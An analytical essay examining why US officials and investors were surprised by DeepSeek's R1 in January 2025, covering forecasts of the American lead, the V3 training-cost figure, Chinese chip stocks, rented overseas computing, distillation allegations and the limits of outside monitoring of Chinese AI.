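Brian Chau, the founder of an AI start-up, gives a personal account of the delay in *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (Chau, 2025). "At no point in 2024 did I hear DeepSeek mentioned in Washington," he writes. That changed in late January 2025. He estimates that people in Washington learn what researchers and companies take for granted about two years late, and he says they had wrongly believed that China was two years behind the United States.

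This is one person's memory of what he heard, and others in the city may have had different conversations. The Cipher Brief's report that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot suggests that some did. Chau also has a policy to argue for. He thinks Washington has fixated on export controls and infrastructure, and he wants more money for neglected parts of American AI.

Other testimony fits his account, with some qualifications. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, testified at the same hearing as Fist. In a section headed "China Has Caught Up", he said he was "as stunned as all of you" (Thierer, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). But Fist told the subcommittee that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind the best American work. Fortune's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer,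 2025) judged that the new administration had been as unprepared as investors. But Trump had been in office for only eight days, so this is weak evidence of what permanent staff knew. Zegart said in the Hoover Institution interview that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA, but she did not explain how she knew.

Chau's figure of two years can be compared with four cases whose dates are at least roughly known.

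| What specialists knew | Public by | Official reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power was central to progress in AI | Summer 2020 | First chip controls, October 2022 | A little over 2 years |
| SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips | July 2022 | Surprise at Huawei's phone, September 2023 | About 14 months |
| The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 | November 2022 | Revised chip controls, October 2023 | About 11 months |
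| DeepSeek built unusually efficient models | May 2024 | Alarm after the sell-off, January 2025 | Under 9 months |

Only the first case supports his figure, and it is a poor example of ignorance. Buchanan had argued in Foreign Affairs in summer 2020 that the United States should focus on computing power, and was working in the White House by the following year. Much of the delay after that was the time it took people who already understood the issue to get a decision. The delay was shortest for DeepSeek, and Chau admits that the news traveled faster than he expected. But it took a record stock market loss to get officials' attention, and the delay might have been much longer without it.

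### Confidence in the American lead

Another explanation is that people saw the evidence but discounted it because they were sure the United States was far ahead. Catherine Thorbecke, the Bloomberg columnist who had written about DeepSeek in 2024, made the harshest version of this argument in a January 2025 column republished by Advisor Perspectives. She blamed "American tech exceptionalism" and the xenophobia she thinks underlies it. She argued that many Americans assume China only copies, and that they were quick to dismiss R1 when they learned Microsoft was investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data without permission.

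Calvello's article in Institutional Investor attributes the surprise to mistaken assumptions and does not appeal to prejudice. He thinks Americans believed that their lead was insurmountable, that money alone would protect it, and that export controls were holding China back more than they were. As an example of the belief about money, he repeats a Bloomberg story about a private dinner in 2024. When asked there whether anything protected his company from competitors, the head of a prominent AI company said yes, because nobody else had raised as many billions.

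CJR reports that technology companies had not expected China to be a serious competitor in AI. Zegart said that people in Washington thought the United States was "really far ahead" in language models, and she suspected that people in Beijing thought so too. At the April hearing, witnesses still warned Congress against dismissing China's progress as imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025).

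It is harder to show that prejudice caused the confidence. The Chinese researchers who told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country was two or three years behind were presumably not prejudiced against China. Prejudice doesn't explain why Schmidt in 2017 and Chaillan in 2021 expected far too much of Chinese AI. And whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs is a factual question, even if some people raised it for bad reasons. The best evidence for Thorbecke's view would be examples of people who read the V2 paper in 2024 and rejected its results because a Chinese company had reported them, but her column includes none. She also lists the language barrier and the shrinking number of foreign reporters in China among the causes, so she partly agrees with those who want more people to read Chinese.

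There is more evidence for misplaced confidence in the export controls, because Nvidia legally sold the A800 and H800 to Chinese companies for most of the controls' first year.

### What technical readers need from China specialists

People who favor reading more Chinese reply that technical experts depend on China specialists more than they admit. Fist, for example, quotes Liang to show that DeepSeek's main problem was chips and not money, and his source is ChinaTalk's translation of the second Waves interview. His team would also need people who read Chinese, because Chinese chipmakers write many of their specifications and disclosures for Chinese customers.

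Buchanan tells students who want to influence policy to "get closer to the tech", but he also has questions that testing a model could not answer. In his interview with ChinaTalk, he said he wanted it to look into how closely companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek work with the Chinese state and military.

The reply goes too far if it means that technical readers need a China specialist to tell them which companies matter. Clark and SemiAnalysis picked out DeepSeek in May 2024, six months before ChinaTalk called it the laboratory to watch. China specialists had more to offer in 2023, before DeepSeek had an impressive model. They remained useful after V2 came out, because the V2 paper did not show whether DeepSeek's owner would keep paying for larger models.

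## The view that the forecasts were roughly right and the reaction was wrong

OpenAI expected a competitor to match its first reasoning model within about half a year, and DeepSeek did so with R1. People who stress this think R1 arrived roughly on schedule, so better monitoring would have revealed little. They think the mistake was in how investors and officials interpreted R1.

### OpenAI's estimate of its own lead

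In June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, told a conference in Washington that her team had spoken to senior officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They included some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025).

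OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, so the forecast was correct.

However, this count compares OpenAI's preview with DeepSeek's finished model, which scores higher. DeepSeek's preview came out less than three months after OpenAI's. OpenAI's lead in public releases was probably two to four months, at or below the bottom of its estimate. OpenAI may instead have counted from the day it had a working model, which would make the lead longer. Its estimate was not far wrong by any of these counts.

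Mulligan gave her account after the event, and the newspaper cites no document from 2024. OpenAI also had a reason to impress officials with its lead. But she admitted that OpenAI had wrongly assumed an American laboratory would catch up first, which does the company no particular credit. The one that did "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab". She called this a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. The stereotype of Chinese people as "copycats", which a contributor to Sinica Podcast also brings up, is a poor explanation for the mistake, because a good copycat would be expected to match o1 within months, as the Chinese lab did after four.

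A good forecast could have reached the government in 2024 and still have been unknown to the officials in charge when it came true, because R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At a panel that July, Mulligan said that OpenAI had spent a lot of time educating people in the previous administration (Aspen Security Forum, *Cracking the Code*, 2025). The election then brought six months or more of turnover, and the company had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters".

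### The $5.6 million

Much of the alarm in January 2025 was about cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had calculated its cost figure by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
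| Final training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are what DeepSeek says it used, but the price is an assumption. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million. The total also leaves out more than the salaries, data centers and chip purchases that Winter-Levy mentioned:

- earlier research, and the smaller experiments DeepSeek ran to choose its model design, training methods and data, both of which DeepSeek explicitly excluded;
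- the chips' time during the rest of the year;
- the further training that turned V3's base model into R1, whose cost DeepSeek reported separately;
- the cost of running the models for users.

Counting the chips' idle or experimental time alone makes the cost much higher. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million, and training V3 took less than a sixth of the year.

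Even in mid-March, AFP's *DeepSeek dims shine of AI stars* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had said R1 cost "just $6 million or so", although the figure was for V3. The article compared this cost of one training run with entire companies' budgets, the "multi-billion-dollar investments in engineers, data centers, and high-performance AI chips" behind ChatGPT and its rivals. It added, however, that specialists suspected the true cost was higher.

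A fairer comparison is between two training runs. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that V3 came closest to, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much to train as V3. That is a considerable difference, but far below the ratio of hundreds or thousands that the press comparison implied.

The comparison changes again when it covers whole companies. Amodei repeated a report, without vouching for it, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. Insiders in China thought it had far fewer. But High-Flyer had paid 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) for the Firefly II supercomputer alone, almost 25 times the cost figure for V3, and that price had been public in Chinese since May 2023. This is one case where a Chinese source would have helped an investor who took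 the V3 figure for the company's total spending, though the investor could also have avoided that mistake by reading the exclusions in DeepSeek's English report.

One reader made the reverse misreading in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay. The reader asked why people expected Nvidia to earn trillions if leading models cost only $10 million to $100 million to train, and suspected that one of these numbers was wrong. Even with better numbers, the cost of a single run would be a poor guide to Nvidia's sales, because companies use many more chips for research, for larger models that are not ready, and for serving users.

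Some people didn't see the figure as a disaster. Aaron Jacobson, a partner at the venture capital firm NEA, told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was "a gut check relative to valuations" and probably not an extinction moment for the companies that had spent billions. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call but also welcomed faster and cheaper ways of building AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*).

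### Amodei's argument from falling costs

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in late January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap as anyone following the trend should have expected. He had a stake in the matter because he runs a competitor, which would suffer if investors believed DeepSeek could do the same work for almost nothing. He had also called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier, and many people thought DeepSeek's success had discredited such controls.

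In Amodei's hypothetical, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If someone then finds a way to get the same result with half the computing, a company that was going to spend $10 million can reach 40% for $5 million, or still spend $10 million and reach about 46%. Amodei says companies choose the better model because it is so valuable. If so, cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

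He guesses that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. Over *m* months, it should then fall by a factor of

4^(*m* ÷ 12).

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote his essay, so a new model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less. Amodei considers V3 worse than Sonnet and allows another factor of two for this. V3 could therefore have cost up to eight times less than Sonnet and still been on trend. At $5.6 million, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million.

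Amodei's result is sensitive to his assumptions. By his own account, DeepSeek trained V3 only seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. On his trend, costs would fall over that period by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after the allowance for quality. V3 was therefore on trend only if Sonnet cost no more than $25 million to $35 million. Amodei put Sonnet's cost at "a few $10M's", which could be above or below that limit, and declined to give the exact number.

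Fist rejected the comparison with Sputnik by estimating a gap of eight months between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He cited Amodei's essay for when Anthropic had finished training Sonnet, so his estimate isn't independent support for Amodei. It measures the time between the end of one model's training and the end of the other's, and it covers only V3. R1, released less than a month after V3, was closer to the American frontier.

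Fist's cost figures fit the trend less well than he suggests. He says V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier, and that costs normally fall fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes about 20 months, so by his figures V3 was about a year ahead of schedule, yet he concludes that it "wasn't too far off" the trend. V3 was less far ahead if it was worse than Sonnet, as Amodei thinks. The tenfold figure may also be too high, since Fist supports it with an outside estimate of how much computing Anthropic used. The claim that V3 was cheap but not astonishing is plausible, but neither Fist nor Amodei proves it.

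### Why several companies could match o1

Amodei thinks R1 was much less interesting as engineering than V3. Like the participants in the closed meeting in China, he thinks it was easy for a while to catch up on reasoning models. His reason is that companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

DeepSeek's own account supports him. *DeepSeek-R1 (2025)* describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. At each of 10,400 steps, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

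If every one of these attempts had run to its length limit, the model would have written about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than learning from it, so the cost could be more than 1.4% of V3's, and R1 itself needed further stages of training. But the project was clearly small next to V3.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. DeepSeek had used it to show that a model could learn to reason well without any human-written examples of reasoning. The big American laboratories learned little about the technology from R1 if they already knew this, but if they didn't, even the best-informed people had reason to be surprised.

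Amodei expected the period in which several companies could keep up to end "rapidly" as everyone spent more on reinforcement learning. For Chinese companies, it lasted longer than that word suggests. Their lag was back to four months in July 2025, but it had grown to almost nine by December.

He also suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its chain of reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the final answer. Showing the reasoning was a product design choice and had nothing to do with how capable the model was.

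Amodei's argument about export controls is more open to dispute. He says that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American laboratories, so the controls did not drive it to innovate. Sebastian Elbaum, one of the fellows Froman consulted, thought that limited hardware had led DeepSeek's engineers to their clever optimizations. Amodei's account better supports the policy he favors, because it implies that the controls had not yet had a real test. It also relies on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips.

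### Anxiety about China

Qian, writing in late 2026, thinks the reaction has lasted because Americans are anxious about losing a race. Misreading a cost figure should not have been enough to sustain it once people read the exclusions. She argues that this anxiety leads Americans to pick out evidence that confirms their fear and then overreact to it. She calls the result the "but China" bundle, a collection of claims about Chinese strengths that people use to argue against regulating AI in the United States.

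According to Qian, these claims mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and individual examples for the whole picture. Talent is an example of the last mistake. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people point to prominent researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot. Qian adds that leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do.

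She uses electricity as an example of mistaking a resource for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. She also points out that China generates less per person. This argument is weaker, because a data center needs spare power, not a high national average.

She makes a similar point about data. Chinese surveillance produces a lot of it, but models learn mostly from the web, where only about 1.1% of content is in Chinese. American companies also now spend a much larger share of their computing on later stages of training, which need specialized data. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that these stages accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026.

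These are good reasons to doubt the claims, but they do not show that people believe them out of anxiety. A cautious official could worry about China simply because the lead is hard to measure. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose" to China. The two statements are consistent, because a country can be well ahead and still badly want to stay there. They need not reflect the anxiety Qian describes, a fear that persists despite good news.

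Some people also profit from the fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration and six days before the market fell, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The story of a race was already well established when DeepSeek became famous. Transformer accepts that some of the people who make these arguments are sincere, so they may reflect both anxiety and self-interest.

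Qian's explanation also works only for people who expected too much of China. OpenAI assumed that an American company would catch up first, and Schmidt said in May 2024 that China was two to three years behind. Anxious people should have been the first to anticipate DeepSeek, so anxiety cannot explain why R1 was a surprise, though it may explain why the alarm lasted.

### Right about the date, wrong about the country

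It makes little difference to OpenAI whether it loses customers to a Chinese competitor or an American one, but the competitor's nationality is what matters to an official responsible for export controls. If Google or Anthropic had matched o1 in January 2025, that official would have had no reason to change anything.

Suppose an official in 2024 had put the chance of someone matching o1 within six months at 80%, and the chance that the first to do so would be Chinese at only 10%. The official would have been right about the timing but would have given what happened only an 8% chance.

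The government needed to know when a Chinese model would reach o1's level, even if three American models got there sooner. OpenAI's forecast that no competitor could catch up in less than four months gave only a minimum for Chinese companies, and DeepSeek took almost exactly that long. An official who trusted OpenAI's forecast completely, but assumed that China would be slower than the fastest American rival, would have been unprepared.

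Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that, for the first time, a Chinese company had demonstrated an expected cost reduction before anyone else, which he calls "geopolitically significant". Michael Horowitz, another of Froman's fellows, concluded more generally that being first may bring only a limited advantage with this generation of models. Both conclusions are reasonable responses to R1. Officials were not overreacting when they began to take Chinese laboratories more seriously, although investors were wrong to treat $5.6 million as the cost of an AI laboratory.

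The trend is also easier to see in retrospect. Fist's sources for the fourfold fall in costs include studies that Epoch published in November 2023 and March 2024, so anyone could have drawn the curve before V3 came out. But the curve does not show which company will produce the next cheap model. Amodei chose his numbers after DeepSeek published V3's cost. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms reduced costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. He thinks progress has since accelerated, and the older figure leaves out better hardware. At the older rate, though, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper than a year-old American model, even after his allowance for quality.

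Amodei's account casts doubt on the idea that there was little to detect. He says that V3 was the real innovation, that people should have noticed it in December, and that Anthropic "certainly did". If so, one American laboratory had about a month's warning from a public report in English, while investors with access to the same report sold their shares only after R1.

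## What published sources cannot show about Chinese AI

DeepSeek disclosed in its V3 report that it trained the model on 2,048 chips, but not how many chips it owned. The total matters more for predicting what DeepSeek could do next, because training one model is only one use for its chips. Outsiders know just as little about how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad or how much they learn from American models.

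### DeepSeek's chips

Public estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock in January 2025 differ almost fourfold, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 A100s | Chinese press in 2023, engineers' paper in 2024 | High-Flyer's Firefly II cluster |
| 2,048 H800s | V3 report | Chips used for one training run |
| Possibly 3,000 H800s | Participants in the closed meeting of January 2025 | Chips DeepSeek had "before the ban" |
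| 50,000 chips | Head of Scale AI | DeepSeek's whole stock |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | Unconfirmed report repeated by Amodei | One generation of Nvidia chips |

The smaller figures are really minimums. The meeting that ChinaTalk translated relied on public information, which leaves out any chip that DeepSeek never mentioned.

There is no published count that outsiders could use to check the larger figures. These figures also do not necessarily imply smuggling, because the Hopper generation includes the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, as well as the H100, which it could not ship to China without a license.

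V3 does not show how many chips DeepSeek had, because the company could have trained it with a stock of either 3,000 H800s or 50,000 Hopper chips. If it had 3,000 H800s, the training run occupied about 68% of them for nearly two months, leaving fewer than 1,000, plus its older A100s, for other work. If it had 50,000 Hopper chips, the run occupied about 4% of them. V3 would be strong evidence that a laboratory can manage with few chips if DeepSeek had the smaller stock, but much weaker evidence if it had the larger one.

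Chinese financial records sometimes contain details that companies do not announce. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) draws on central-bank records about companies linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, but the company denies diverting any illegally. The records list up to 764 servers and computing modules, many of them at a data center in Shanghai. One transaction covers 128 eight-processor servers, valued at up to $450,000 each, with a listed combined speed of 989 quadrillion operations a second.

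That comes to about 966 trillion operations per processor, roughly what an H800 can do with 16-bit numbers. The restricted H100 calculates just as fast, and the records don't show when or how the servers entered the country. A reader of Chinese can therefore learn a lot from such documents but still can't tell whether anyone broke the law.

Criminal cases also provide partial evidence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $450,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 44,000 chips, enough to cover the difference between the low and high estimates for DeepSeek. The charges are not proof, newer servers may cost more, and the paper does not connect the servers to DeepSeek. But if smuggling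 can happen on that scale, the lack of a public record is a poor reason to reject the 50,000-chip figure.

### Rented computing power

A company can also train models on chips it does not own. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia this way.

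A data center's tenants are harder to identify than the data center itself. The investment bank Natixis estimated that 32% of operating data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was linked to China, based on the owners and tenants it could identify. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that the share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Neither figure shows how much of the capacity Chinese companies use to train models and how much they use to serve customers.

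This uncertainty affects estimates of China's total computing power. Natixis cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts rented overseas capacity at 23% of the total in 2026, and adds that Southeast Asia hosts about two-thirds of that capacity. By those figures, about 15% of China's computing power is in a region where outsiders cannot identify many of the tenants.

Company accounts can show that an operator depends on one large customer without identifying that customer. The Singapore operator DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, according to a Reuters finding relayed in the Korean-language article *US to Block China's Use of AI Chips Abroad* (Hwang, 2026). Reuters presumed that the customer was ByteDance.

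The American government began to close this route in November 2026. A new rule requires a license when a data center provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. If DeepSeek had rented its V3 cluster abroad, the cluster would have been more than two and a half times that limit.

The rule also requires companies to find out things that outsiders have had to guess. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An earlier rule, published in January, required applicants for certain chip exports to give the government a list of remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies (Federal Register, 2026). The government may therefore soon know much more than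 the public.

Even these answers could be misleading. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that the customer who signs the contract may not be the one who benefits. An intermediary could train a model for a Chinese company, or spread the work over several connected sites.

It is too early to measure the effect of closing the route. Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to three unnamed people cited in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. This suggests that the companies expected losing the route to hurt them. After the rule came out, Asian data centers offered American buyers the capacity they had meant for Chinese customers, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace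 China demand*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. The story also reported that the hourly price of an advanced Nvidia chip, the B300, fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19.

The price is weak evidence because, by the same account, it was already falling in October, before the government acted. The figures and the explanation both come from the head of a start-up building an exchange for computing power, who declined to name the sellers or the buyers. At $7.19, the chip still cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier.

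The effect will also vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depended more heavily on overseas data centers, while others combined Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

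Closing the route could make Chinese AI harder to observe. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. American rules can require a data center operator in Malaysia to identify its customers, but they give Washington little leverage over a data center in China that runs on Huawei chips. Outsiders would then have to rely on estimates of Huawei's output. Anthropic cites one that puts it at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, but the estimate is based on the two companies' product plans, not deliveries.

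### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against some of the most advanced American models. Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation and told Washington not to make "unfounded accusations". In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that the agencies alleged something more specific than ordinary distillation. They said Chinese companies had used unauthorized access to extract restricted capabilities, a claim that Lee says is still contested.

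The companies' statements do not directly address each other either. In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and it attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to the Reuters story in The Business Times. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in Kimi K3 came from original changes to the model's architecture. Because Moonshot said this before Anthropic's accusation, its denial does not address Anthropic's evidence. Both statements could be partly true, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on a competitor's answers.

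Even an undisputed count of exchanges would not show how much they contributed. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 0.2 trillion tokens, about 1.4% of what DeepSeek used for V3's main training. R1-Zero learned to reason from no more than about that much text. A small amount of well-chosen text can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, but it matters much less if it repeats what the model already knows.

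To measure properly how much American models' answers contributed to a Chinese model, someone would have to train the model twice, with and without those answers, and compare the results. Only the developer has the data to do that. Anthropic can see what a suspicious account asked and what Claude replied, but not whether anyone used the replies in training. Tests of the finished model are inconclusive because it may have picked up American models' habits from the large amount of their text on the web.

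Anthropic believes that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. It described the lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". Its paper does not estimate how much of the difference each measure would account for, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But it also cites Chinese sources, including a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. These admissions make it more likely that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how many months it saves.

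American companies have since made distillation harder, but the restrictions on rented computing power arrived at almost the same time, so a slowdown in Chinese progress would not by itself show how much distillation had helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures might have different effects. Blocking distillation should delay updates to existing models first, because it affects the later stages of training, while the loss of computing power should mainly delay new flagship models, which need a large initial training run.

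The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 does not fit neatly into either category. The model is a new flagship with about 3 trillion parameters, but Reuters' source linked the delay to safeguards against distillation and thought the computing rule could add to it. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta as it has become harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, any slowdown at Moonshot would understate how much it gains from distillation overall.

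Distillation can complicate even a simple capability test. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If that happened during an evaluation, the tester would unknowingly have scored an American model. Testers can rule this out by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Unreleased models and benchmark scores

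That precaution is impossible when a developer keeps its model closed. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. Alibaba's later Qwen 4 is available only through the company's own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model in late November, was open-weight.

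A model that nobody outside the company can use is a bigger problem. ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models assumes that Chinese companies release theirs quickly, but participants in the closed meeting of January 2025 said that the big technology companies had to keep a low profile and could not release too often, even though their models were not weak. This was one hypothesis about why DeepSeek had stood out. If it was right, public releases made China look weaker than it was, at least at that time.

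Published papers occasionally reveal something about unreleased work, as the V3 report did when it mentioned R1. Most other information comes from leaks. Reuters learned from unnamed sources the planned size of GLM-5.5 and the likely release date of Moonshot's Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Such leaks help predict when a model will arrive, but a parameter count is a poor guide to its capability. Zhipu claims that its new GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times that size.

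Benchmark scores, by contrast, can overstate a model's ability, because developers may train it to do well on well-known tests. Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis added in late 2026, which is consistent with tuning to the old tests. But they may simply be worse at the new ones, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. CAISI's results for V4 Pro are just as ambiguous, because the model's shortfall was not confined to private tests.

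A better check would be to write new questions of the same type and difficulty as those in an existing benchmark, and compare the scores. A model should score about the same on both sets if it has learned the skill, and much worse on the new one if it has learned only the test. Testing American models in the same way would show whether this problem is more common among Chinese developers. The testers could keep the new questions secret if they ran the model themselves, but a closed model's owner would receive every question they asked.

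### What people in China tell outsiders

Interviews could answer some of these questions if more people were willing to talk. In CJR, Viola Zhou describes founders who avoid attention and foreign outlets that cannot get visas. She also explains that Chinese reporters hear more because the state runs most of China's mainstream media, so founders can be confident that a domestic article will not sound critical of the authorities. But domestic interviews are least likely to cover politically awkward subjects such as smuggled chips.

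Researchers can be much more open than founders. After R1 came out, the reporter Zhou found many of DeepSeek's researchers on X, discussing technical problems with their American counterparts. Zhou knew the language and the industry but could not follow these conversations. An American engineer could have followed them easily and asked questions.

Some published material also disappears. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, posted "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" online, and it circulated widely in the industry before it was removed. AFP mentions the post in *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, published in The Straits Times, but does not say who removed it. Chen still told AFP that the combined American measures amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Anyone who wanted his original argument needed to have saved a copy, as ChinaTalk did with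 the summary of the closed meeting.

Closed databases create a similar problem on a larger scale. China has been withdrawing military journals from foreign readers. If it did the same with academic journals, a watchboard like the one Hannas and his colleagues built would lose one of its main sources. The loss would matter less for judging language models from companies that publish in English, such as DeepSeek.

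### Who could fill the gaps

People who read Chinese can help most in finding out about financing, ownership and what those in the industry tell each other about distillation. They could find many more records like the ones Reuters used, and they would know which statements came from a company's own publicity. They could seldom produce a complete count of chips, because a company that obtained chips illegally has strong reason to leave them out of its records.

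Technical testing is the best way to find out what a released model can do, whether it has memorized the benchmarks, and whether the developer's efficiency claims are plausible. Testers don't need to know Chinese to run tests in English. But they can test a model only once they have access to it, and they cannot infer from its abilities how many chips its developer owns.

Governments need secret intelligence or information from companies to learn about chip stockpiles, data-center tenants and unreleased models. Much of the company information is held outside China. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, at least for the first sale. Data-center operators in Malaysia and Singapore know who pays them, and American AI companies have logs of the accounts they suspect of distillation. The Commerce Department can demand some of this information as a condition of a license. It has no comparable power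 over a Chinese laboratory, so governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies to learn about an unreleased model in Beijing unless the company disclosed it.

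## Whether surprises shrank once monitoring grew after January 2025

Western governments and researchers have watched Chinese AI much more closely since R1. They have mostly tested models that Chinese companies have already released, which is the easiest kind of monitoring to do from outside. If too little monitoring caused the shock of January 2025, later releases should have been less surprising. Four releases allow a rough check: Kimi K2 in July 2025, DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

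Four cases can't prove much. Everyone involved also remembered R1, which would have made another Chinese success less startling even without more monitoring. There is also no good measure of surprise. The main evidence is share prices, which move for many reasons, and the wording of news stories, which journalists have an incentive to make dramatic.

### What governments and researchers added

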